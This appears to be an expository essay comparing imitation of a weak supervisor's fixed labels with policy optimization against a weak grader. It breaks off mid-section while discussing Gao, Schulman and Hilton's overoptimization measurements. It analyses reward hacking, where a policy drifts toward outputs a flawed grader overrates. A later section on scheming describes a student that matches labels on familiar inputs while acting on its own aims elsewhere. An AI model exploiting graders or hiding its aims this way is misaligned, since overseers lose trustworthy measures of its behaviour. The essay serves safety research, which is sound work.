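# Imitating a weak supervisor's fixed labels versus optimizing a policy against a weak grader

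## Two ways to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgments

Developers train language models on judgments of their work, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two replies a user would prefer. These judgments come from human raters and other models. The method depends on the judge's ability to tell good work from bad, which fails when the model in training is more capable than the judge. In that case, the judge is called a *weak supervisor* and the model it trains is called a *strong model*.

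A developer can train a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgments in two ways. In *fixed-label imitation*, the supervisor labels a set of examples that the developer chose beforehand, and the strong model learns to reproduce the labels. In *policy search*, the strong model produces its own outputs, a *grader* scores them, and some procedure changes or selects the outputs to raise the scores. People disagree about whether these are two problems or one. Some think the supervisor's mistakes act as noise under imitation and as loopholes under policy search. Others see both methods as selection on an imperfect measure, with more selection in one than in the other.

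### Fixed-label imitation

The usual version of the procedure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For their classification tasks, they split a dataset with known answers in half. To make the weak supervisor, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it a little further) on the true answers for one half. They then used its predictions on the other half as labels to train a much larger model, the *student*, which never saw the true answers to those questions.

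So everything the supervisor will contribute sits in a file before the student's training begins. The file holds pairs of an example and a weak label, and the training objective is to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ examples and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the weak supervisor's label for it. The student's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, its output on the example is $f_\theta(x_i)$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the output gets further from the label.

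Burns and colleagues trained the student with a cross-entropy loss, and on the classification tasks their labels were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct. The student's loss on that example is lowest, at about 0.61, when it also gives 70%. If it gives 99%, its loss is about 1.39, even if that confidence is justified. The student therefore minimizes the loss by copying the supervisor exactly, including its uncertainty and errors. Burns and colleagues also note that, with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should end up no better than the supervisor. Any improvement over the supervisor has to come from something other than the objective. They hoped that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so that a short training run on flawed labels would draw out an existing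 ability rather than have to teach a new one.

### Policy search

Policy search needs prompts and a grader, but no file of answers to copy, because the model writes the answers during training. The strong model is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses outputs. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, describes the training loop. The system samples several answers to each prompt, the grader scores each answer, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. In the guide's worked example, the policy is o4-mini, a reasoning model, and half of its score comes from a different model, GPT-4o, which rates a written explanation between 0 and 1. GPT-4o has a reference answer to compare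 with, but a weak supervisor on a hard task may have only its own judgment.

The objective is to make the average score as large as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. $y$ is an output sampled from the policy, $r(x,y)$ is the grader's score for it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such samples. The policy is trained only on the scores of outputs it has produced, because the formula includes no examples of good outputs.

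The grader can be a person, a language model instructed to judge outputs (an LLM judge), or a reward model, which is trained on many comparisons to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the first model against the reward model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", so the grader's number is the *proxy score* here, and the quality or correctness it should measure is the *true score*.

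RLHF uses both methods. The reward model first learns by imitation from a fixed set of comparisons, and then a policy optimizes against it. If the reward model stays unchanged during that second stage, it is a *frozen grader*.

### What the model in training can change

Much of the later argument depends on where the parameters $\theta$ appear in each objective. In the imitation objective, they appear inside the loss, which is averaged over a fixed list of examples, so training changes the student's outputs but not the examples or labels. In the policy-search objective, they appear in the distribution over which the average is taken, so training changes which outputs the grader judges and how often. For example, if the grader slightly overrates long answers, the policy learns to write longer ones. The next batch is then longer than any the grader has seen, and the grader's judgments of that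 batch determine the next update.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) draws this contrast in its definitions of offline and online RLHF. In offline RLHF, the feedback is a fixed log that the fitted model does not influence. In online RLHF, each round collects feedback on outputs from a policy derived from earlier feedback, and the reward model is then refitted to all the feedback collected so far. Optimizing against a frozen grader falls between the two, because the supervisor makes all its judgments before optimization begins, but the grader scores outputs that the policy produces during optimization.

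A grader's test results are harder to interpret for the same reason. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) shows that an evaluation on a fixed set of responses can differ from the risk in deployment when the model's own responses follow another distribution. Even if a grader is right on 95% of last month's outputs, its accuracy on the outputs of a policy that has since trained against it has to be measured separately.

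However, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed data also create a mismatch, because the policy trains on responses it would be unlikely to write, and this biases what it learns. Training on the policy's own outputs reduces that problem, but it takes more computation and is somewhat unstable when the outputs are poor.

### Why weak models stand in for people

The practical worry behind this research is that human supervisors may be unable to judge a strong model's work. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any reviewer to tell reliably whether it follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. This case is hard to study in an experiment because people who cannot check the code also cannot check whether the training succeeded.

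Using a small model as the supervisor avoids this problem. The researchers choose tasks with known answers, withhold the answers from the student, and use them afterward to measure its performance. They can repeat the experiment with any pair of models, and they need no human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the standard study of optimizing a policy against an imperfect grader, uses a similar substitution. A large reward model replaces the human and supplies the true score, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences serve as graders.

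Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in the analogy that probably make the results look better than they should. First, future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas today's student models have had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Copying the supervisor's errors could therefore be a bigger problem with human supervisors than it is in the experiments. Second, the pretraining data already contain examples of people doing many of the test tasks at a human level. An ability that no text demonstrated might be harder to draw out.

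### Measuring success and failure

Researchers commonly evaluate fixed-label imitation by *performance gap recovered* (PGR). PGR compares the performance of three models on the same test: the weak supervisor, the student, and a second copy of the strong model trained on true labels, whose performance serves as the ceiling.

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

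If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points and the PGR is 50%. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0%, one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below zero. PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling of 80% also give a PGR of 50%. PGR is also an average over a test set that the student did not influence.

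Researchers studying policy search track both the proxy score and the true score during optimization. Both scores often rise at first. If the true score then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, this is called *overoptimization*.

The simplest form of policy search is *best-of-n*. The model generates n outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The model's weights never change, and n sets the strength of the selection. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a larger n raises the score on the reward model but also the risk of reward hacking, which means a high score without the quality that the score should indicate. *Reinforcement learning against a grader* is the sample, score and update loop from OpenAI's guide. It changes the weights, and because each update builds on the previous one, the policy can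 end up producing outputs that the starting model almost never would.

*KL distance* (from Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far it has travelled. For a single prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ the optimized one, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Researchers average the result over prompts. Take a model that at first gives answer A or answer B with equal probability and after training gives A nine times in ten. The KL distance is about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swap the two policies in the formula and the result is 0.51, so "distance" is a loose word for it. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the score to keep the policy near its starting point.

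For best-of-n, the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives the KL distance without any measurement. Gao and colleagues treat it as the exact value, but *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes it as an upper bound. The formula gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even choosing the best of 1,000 samples stays fairly close to the original model. KL distance is an imperfect measure of optimization, though, because a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect its score.

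### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the law covers. In their general case, a "regulator" has a goal that they cannot observe directly, so they act on a metric that has so far correlated with it. In model training, the developer is the regulator and the grader's score is the metric.

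**Regressional Goodhart** occurs whenever a metric equals the goal plus random error, because selecting for a high metric also selects for a lucky error. The candidate with the best exam result is probably able, and probably also had a good day. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in ability. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, but the gain is smaller than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

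**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Someone who has learned to predict storm damage from its readings will be wrong in the worst storms. This may happen because the rule was too simple and only happened to fit ordinary conditions, or because conditions change beyond some boundary. Unlike in the exam example, further selection can make things worse.

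**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone intervenes on a measure that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Grades correlate with learning because learning causes better grades, so a teacher who raises the grades in the register does not increase learning.

**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second party. In the cobra story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead snakes, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant count the teacher's altered grades as causal Goodhart only if the teacher is the regulator. If the regulator judges the teacher by those grades, they count the case as adversarial.

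Manheim and Garrabrant call a metric's failure adversarial only when "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse". They state a knowledge condition in only one branch, adversarial misalignment, where the agent acts "knowing" that the regulator will select on the metric. In the other branch, which they name after the cobras, the regulator offers an incentive that adds the metric to the agent's existing goals, and the agent's pursuit of the metric causes the failure.

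Later writers have used looser wording. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversaries who "attempt to game the chosen proxy", and Gao and colleagues say the effect occurs when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". Neither phrase mentions a separate goal. The adversarial category also overlaps with the others, since an adversary can cause damage through noise, extreme cases or causal interference. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls it "extremely broad compared to the others". A policy that has learned to produce outputs its grader wrongly accepts looks adversarial under the loose wording, but the strict wording first requires evidence that the policy is an agent with its own goal and not simply the result of an optimization process.

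### Where the two views disagree

If policy search turns a supervisor's errors into a new kind of error, its failures should look adversarial, and a more capable policy should find more of them in the same grader. If it only applies more selection to existing errors, regressional and extremal effects should account for most of the damage, and the grader's quality should matter more than the policy's strength. The answer also affects how much a good PGR matters. Suppose a student learns from weak labels to judge answers much better than its supervisor could, and a developer then uses that student as the grader for a new policy. Burns and colleagues left open whether such a grader would remain reliable under reinforcement learning. If search only adds selection, the student's accuracy on fixed examples should help a good deal in predicting this, at least for moderate amounts of selection, but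 it may help very little if search creates a new kind of error.

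## The case that the two setups fail in different ways

On this view, a weak supervisor does limited damage as a source of fixed labels but can do almost any amount as a grader, because only training against a grader can move the model's outputs toward the supervisor's mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as ordinary fine-tuning with another loss function. It lists shifting distributions, reward hacking and instability among the main problems, because the model learns from scores on outputs it has just written.

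### Errors that training cannot move

If the supervisor mislabelled 109 of the 1,000 examples, those 109 labels stay wrong for the whole run. The student cannot add wrong labels or affect which examples have them.

The student also gains nothing by finding new errors in the supervisor's judgment. Suppose the supervisor would accept any proof that ends with the words "as required", but the file contains no such proof. The loss is an average over the file, so discovering this weakness would not change the student's loss. In policy search, a policy that adds the words gets a higher score, and the next update makes the words more common.

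A student can still copy an error that follows a pattern, since the pattern helps it predict the labels, but it then repeats a mistake the supervisor already makes.

### A bound on the student's error

A short proof makes "limited damage" precise. Let $y(x)$ be the correct answer to question $x$, $\tilde{y}(x)$ the supervisor's label and $f(x)$ the student's answer, and draw $x$ from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Suppose the student is wrong on $x$. If the label is also wrong, the supervisor has erred. If the label is right, the student disagrees with it. Every question that the student gets wrong therefore falls under at least one of these two headings, and so

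$$P(f \neq y) \;\le\; P(\tilde{y} \neq y) + P(f \neq \tilde{y})$$

On the labelled distribution, the student's error rate is at most the supervisor's error rate plus the student's rate of disagreement with the labels. If the supervisor is wrong on 10.9% of questions and the student disagrees with it on 3%, the student is wrong on at most 13.9%. This bound holds regardless of the size of the student, the training method or the pattern of the errors.

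A developer can also estimate the disagreement rate without knowing any true answers. The supervisor labels more examples from the same source, and the developer counts how often the student's answers differ from those labels. The examples must be new, because a student that had memorized its training labels would never disagree with them.

The same reasoning with the roles swapped gives a lower limit on the student's error rate. In the example, the student must be wrong on at least 7.9% of questions, because it can't correct the supervisor more often than it disagrees. When the labels are yes or no, each disagreement either fixes one of the supervisor's mistakes or adds a new one, so a 3% disagreement rate can lower or raise the error rate by up to three percentage points. A student that closely follows its supervisor can't be much worse than the supervisor, but it isn't guaranteed to be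 better.

Under stronger assumptions, the second term changes sign. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error *minus* their disagreement, which it calls the misfit. Both quantities are squared distances rather than counts of wrong answers, and the proof assumes that the strong model can represent the true answers exactly.

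A student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can be more accurate than the supervisor for a geometric reason. Training picks the function closest to the labels from all the functions the student can represent. If the truth is one of those functions and the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, then moving from the labels to the closest function reduces the squared distance to the truth by at least the squared distance moved. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit, the squared distance between the student and the labels, is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. Extra error terms appear when the student can only approximate the truth or the dataset is small, but they shrink as the student becomes more expressive and the dataset grows.

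In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to cross-entropy, the loss that Burns and colleagues used. They note that the set of functions a real strong model can represent may well not be convex, so they also prove a version for weighted averages of k strong models, with an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

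These theorems describe a favourable case, and a developer can't easily check whether a given student meets their conditions. If it does, the further the student ends up from its weak labels after training, the larger its guaranteed improvement. No such guarantee can hold in general for a policy that scores higher with a weak grader, as the worked example below shows.

### Noise, and what selection does to it

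If the supervisor's errors are noise, it helps to know how much harm noise can do when someone selects on it. Gao and colleagues give the formula for regressional Goodhart. Suppose that the goal is normally distributed and the proxy equals the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise. The best estimate of the goal then rises in a straight line with the proxy. The slope of that line is the covariance of goal and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the noise is independent, the covariance is just the variance of the goal, and so

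$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the goal has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, the goal accounts for a fraction of 0.8 of the proxy's variance, and selection that raises the proxy by 10 points raises the goal by 8. With a noise variance of 12, the fraction is 0.25 and the goal rises by 2.5. The fraction never reaches zero, so more selection always helps with this kind of noise, even if only a little.

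Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the true score would rise whenever the proxy score rose. In their experiments the true score eventually fell, so either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or some other mechanism was at work. This is useful evidence for the view that policy search introduces a new kind of failure, because a grader whose noise met those assumptions could not have produced that curve.

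*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) bears on the first of those two explanations. It studies the same simple model, in which a metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge discrepancies are rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution. The metric and the goal then become negatively correlated among the highest values of the metric, so a higher score there goes with a worse result even though nobody is gaming the metric. A falling true score could therefore come from old errors with a thick tail, and doesn't prove that a new kind of error has appeared.

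"Label noise" is a better name than "regressional" for what happens in fixed-label imitation. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional and extremal effects "require selection pressure", and nothing in imitation selects outputs by their score. The formula predicts how disappointed a person will be after picking the high scorers, whereas the student only fits labels, and random errors in opposite directions partly cancel as it fits many of them. Some selection does enter if a developer trains twenty students and keeps the one that agrees best with the weak labels, but that selection is mild. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also expresses doubt that the regressional category belongs under Goodhart's law, because the statistical relationship between proxy and goal still holds among the selected cases.

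### What policy search is heading for

For policy search there is an exact formula for the policy that training would reach if it succeeded completely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective, in which the developer subtracts a multiple of the KL distance from the average score. For a single prompt it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

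Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\beta$ is the penalty, in points of score, for each nat of distance from it. A small $\beta$ allows strong optimization.

To find the best policy, write out the KL distance and collect everything into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its total, and define

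$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Replacing the numerator by $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, which gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/$\beta$).

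*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier instead, and notes that it applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic correctness checks.

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about the odds between two outputs:

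$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the grader scores a wrong answer 0.1 higher than a right one. This multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 148 at $\beta = 0.02$. The harm from an error in a file of labels is proportional to the number of labels it affects, whereas an error in a grader's scores changes the odds exponentially.

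Korbak and colleagues point out that with no KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. This would happen even with a perfect grader, though the model would then lose only its variety. If the grader is flawed, the one remaining output may also be a mistake.

Korbak and colleagues also describe ordinary supervised training as reducing a divergence, in that case from the distribution of the training data. Both methods thus move the model toward a target, which is the labelled data in imitation and $\pi^*$ in policy search. The target $\pi^*$ depends on the grader's score for every output the policy could write, including outputs nobody has looked at.

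They also distinguish training that goes wrong because the developer specified the wrong target from training that fails to reach its target. The argument is that the two setups fail differently even when training reaches its target. A model that perfectly optimizes the imitation loss reproduces the supervisor's labels, so it is as wrong as the supervisor. Perfectly optimizing the policy-search objective instead produces $\pi^*$, which can be far less accurate than the grader.

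### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 30% of a policy's outputs are correct before training, and the grader scores these at 0.9. Another 69% are wrong in ordinary ways and score 0.1. The last 1% are wrong but so plausible that they score 1.0.

The grader can first be used as a labeller, with each score read as the chance that it accepts the output. It then correctly labels 90% of the correct outputs, 90% of the ordinary wrong ones and none of the plausible wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 89%. In 1,000 typical outputs, it will mislabel 109 on average, by rejecting 30 correct ones and accepting 69 ordinary wrong ones and all 10 plausible wrong ones. A student that learned to accept every plausible wrong output would lose one percentage point of accuracy as a result.

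The same grader can then be used for policy search. At $\beta = 0.1$, the correct outputs get a weight of $0.30 \times e^{9}$, or about 2,431. The ordinary wrong outputs get $0.69 \times e^{1}$, about 1.9, and the plausible wrong ones get $0.01 \times e^{10}$, about 220. Dividing each weight by the total gives the middle column of this table, and the same calculation at $\beta = 0.02$ gives the last column.

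| | Before training | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 92% | 17% |
| Ordinary wrong | 69% | 0.07% | almost 0% |
| Plausible wrong | 1% | 8% | 83% |
| Mean score | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Grader's accuracy on these outputs | 89% | 83% | 15% |
| KL distance from the start (nats) | 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Moderate optimization against the grader removes nearly all the ordinary mistakes and triples the share of correct answers. Accuracy is highest, at about 93%, when $\beta$ is near 0.14. At lower values of $\beta$, there are hardly any ordinary mistakes left to remove, and further optimization mostly replaces correct answers with plausible wrong ones. Correct answers and plausible wrong ones are equally common when $\beta$ is about 0.029. At 0.02, the policy is less accurate than before training.

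The mean score rises from 0.35 to 0.91 to 0.98, so a developer who watched only the score would think the run was going well and still improving. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this danger in general terms. A proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimization, but stronger optimization can then push the system into a region where it behaves very differently.

Making the blind spot rarer helps imitation much more than it helps policy search. Suppose plausible wrong answers make up 0.01% of the starting outputs instead of 1%. The expected number among the 1,000 labelled examples falls from 10 to 0.1, so there are probably none. Under policy search, the plausible wrong answers still overtake the correct ones, but at a $\beta$ of about 0.012 instead of 0.029. The developer can therefore optimize only about 2.4 times harder, measured by $1/\beta$, before an error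 that is 100 times rarer takes over.

An audit of 3,000 starting outputs before training would also miss such a rare error about three times in four. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies. The example assumes only that a few wrong answers happen to score well. Whether such answers count as adversarial is a separate question, since nothing in the example has a goal of its own.

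The formula describes only where training would end. A policy has to sample a plausible wrong answer before the score can reinforce it, and a real run may stop early or never sample one. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain, for example, why the average reward in real RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL distance. The example uses invented scores, so it proves that an 89% accurate grader can lead to a 17% accurate policy, but not that real graders often do.

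### The same inequality on a moving distribution

The reasoning behind the imitation bound also applies to policy search. When the policy writes a wrong output, the grader either rejects it or wrongly accepts it. The share of wrong outputs is therefore at most the share the grader rejects plus the grader's error rate, both measured on the policy's own outputs.

Before training, 70% of the outputs in the example are wrong. The grader rejects 65% and errs on 11%, so the inequality holds narrowly. At $\beta = 0.02$, 83% are wrong, the grader rejects only 2%, and it errs on 85%. The inequality still holds but no longer offers any protection. The grader scores each output as it did before, but its error rate has risen because the policy now writes mostly the kind of output the grader misjudges.

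*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference the "reward-model generalization gap," meaning the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's distribution.

Developers need to check the two setups differently. In fixed-label imitation, the supervisor's error rate on the labelled distribution is constant, so an estimate made before training from a sample of carefully checked labels remains good afterward. In policy search, the same check gives 89% accuracy at the start but reveals almost nothing about the trained policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises developers to test the final system with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, however high its reward-model score.

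### Verdicts and answers

In the example, the student judges outputs, while the policy writes them. The student's 89% accuracy and the policy's 17% accuracy are therefore for different tasks, and the gap between them doesn't measure how much worse policy search is.

In a fairer comparison, the student would write answers too, for example by imitating answers written by the supervisor. If each question has a single correct answer, the same bound applies. When the supervisor answers 11% of the questions wrongly, the student is wrong on at most 11% plus the percentage on which it disagrees with the supervisor.

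The student could also imitate the outputs that the grader accepted. Of the 1,000 outputs in the example, the grader accepts 349 on average, of which 270 are correct, 69 are ordinary mistakes and 10 are plausible wrong answers. A student that reproduced this mixture would be right 77% of the time, up from 30% at the start, but plausible wrong answers would make up 3% of its output instead of 1%. However, using the grader's verdicts to choose what the student copies is a mild form of policy search. The two setups are clearly separate only when the student learns verdicts or copies the supervisor's own answers.

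### Questions unlike the labelled ones

The bound holds only on the labelled distribution. This is a serious objection because developers want strong models for work that their supervisors can't judge. A student might learn from labels on short programs and then assess very long ones. The supervisor's error rate could be much higher on long programs, and so could the student's disagreement with the labels the supervisor would have given, but nobody has measured either.

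A small shift in distribution does limited harm. If no event is more than five percentage points more likely in use than on the labelled distribution, the upper bound on the student's error rate rises by only five points, from 13.9% to 18.9% in the earlier example. If the shift is large, the bound is too loose to be useful.

Choosing what to label also involves a trade-off. Ansh, in a LessWrong post about supervising models more capable than their overseers, suggests that weak labels might still work well if the labeller covers only a small part of the distribution, such as the cases where it is very confident. This should shrink the first term of the bound by making the labels more accurate, but it increases the distance to real use because the file is less like the questions the student will be given later. Ansh's preferred plan goes further in the same direction. People would train models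 with strong supervision in hard fields where they can check the work, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, and rely on the training to carry over to fields where they can't. The labels would contain few errors, and nearly all the risk would come from the change of field.

Someone defending the two-failures view can reply that a shift after imitation has no particular direction. Users choose the questions, usually without regard to whether the supervisor would have been wrong about them. In policy search, training itself causes a shift toward whatever the grader overrates. This reply works for ordinary use but fails when the student's verdicts affect what it sees next. If people learn which applications a trained screening model accepts, they will write more applications of that kind. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly criticizes tests on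 fixed datasets, which can't detect a strong Goodhart effect that appears only after an algorithm has changed its environment. The reply also fails if a developer uses the student to grade a new policy, because the student is then the grader in a policy search, even if the imitation ended safely.

### A student with its own aims

The argument so far assumes that the student only fits labels. But a strong model might have aims of its own and understand that developers will judge it by its agreement with the labels. It could match the labels on all inputs that resemble the training data and act differently on others. Its measured disagreement would be close to zero and the bound would hold, but the behaviour that mattered would occur on inputs the bound doesn't cover.

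Researchers call this *scheming*, and Ansh proposes to evaluate training methods separately for models that scheme and models that don't. For models that don't, researchers can withhold the true answers and measure how well the method does, as Burns and colleagues did. For scheming models, a red team would build copies of the model that try to undermine the method, and a blue team would have to show that the method still works on them. Ansh thinks this test is probably too harsh on methods for learning from weak labels. Some of these methods analyse a model's internal workings, so the red team would need permission to shape those workings directly, which real scheming models probably could not do to the same degree. Ansh still finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that such methods work on scheming models, but doesn't consider this a fatal problem. A commenter under the post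 expects that no method of this kind could pass the red-team test.

This objection contradicts the simple view that imitation fails through noise and policy search fails through exploitation. A scheming student meets even Manheim and Garrabrant's strict definition of adversarial Goodhart, and it could have been trained without any policy search.

On the other hand, the supervisor's mistakes don't contribute to this failure. The same student would match perfectly correct labels just as readily and then act on its own aims elsewhere. The imitation loss doesn't reward it for having those aims either, so they would have to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining or an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The claim that fixed labels limit the harm from a weak supervisor's errors therefore still holds despite the objection. But it doesn't show that the student is safe, because a developer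 can't tell from close agreement with the labels whether the student would act on aims of its own elsewhere.

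## The case that both are one problem under different amounts of selection

A defender of the single-problem view can accept that a policy may end up far less accurate than its grader, but denies that this requires a new kind of error. On this view, the supervisor makes the same mistakes in both setups, and the damage depends on how strongly the procedure favours outputs that the supervisor wrongly likes. Fixed-label imitation hardly favours them, reinforcement learning can favour them heavily, and several common procedures fall in between.

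Even imitation involves selection, but of parameters rather than outputs. Training moves through many settings of the student's parameters toward those that agree best with the labels. Agreement on a finite set of examples is only a proxy for accuracy on new ones. If training pushes agreement too far, the student overfits, and its accuracy on new questions falls while agreement keeps rising. Both Gao and colleagues and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law.

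### From copying to reinforcement learning by degrees

A short calculation gives this view some of its best support. Suppose the grader accepts output $y$ with probability $a(y)$, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate whatever the grader accepted. If the imitation is perfect, the new model gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,a(y)$. Then the developer does the same again with the new model and the same grader. After $k$ rounds,

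$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,a(y)^k = \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\log a(y)}$$

This is the formula for $\pi^*$, the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where $\log a(y)$ is the score and $1/k$ is the penalty $\beta$. Every round does the same thing, though one round amounts to imitating approved outputs and a hundred amount to strong optimization. In the earlier example with plausible wrong answers, accuracy would peak at about 95% after three rounds, and the plausible wrong answers would overtake the correct ones after 33 rounds.

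Best-of-n has almost the same form. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $n-1$ outputs must all score lower, so if there are no ties

$$\pi_n(y) = n\,\pi_0(y)\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

With n = 1, nothing changes. With n = 16, the odds of getting an output at the 99th percentile of scores, relative to one at the median, rise by a factor of about 28,000. This factor is the same whether the high score comes from quality or from a mistake by the grader.

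### Five procedures in order

The table orders five procedures by how much the strong model influences the data it is judged on. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a dataset of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

| Procedure | Source of the judged outputs | Does training change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-label imitation | A dataset the developer chose beforehand | No |
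| DPO | Pairs of responses from before training, often by the starting model | No |
| Best-of-n | Fresh outputs of the starting model | No, but the grader picks which one the user receives |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the grader's picks | Outputs of the model from the previous round | Yes, once per round |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs of the current policy | Yes, at every update |

Developers also mix these procedures. They can run DPO repeatedly on fresh outputs, a setup in which Zhou (2026) found exploitation, or retrain the grader on the new outputs, which changes the grader's errors too.

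Influence over the data differs from strength of selection. Choosing the best of 60,000 outputs comes earlier in the table than one small reinforcement-learning update, but it selects much more strongly. If the single-problem view is right, damage should increase with the strength of selection, so its defenders need a way to measure that strength across methods.

### What Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

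Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. As the true score, they used the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. In each pair of responses, the one this "gold" model scored higher was always labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning separately. The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

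The true score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, using the square root of the KL distance, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

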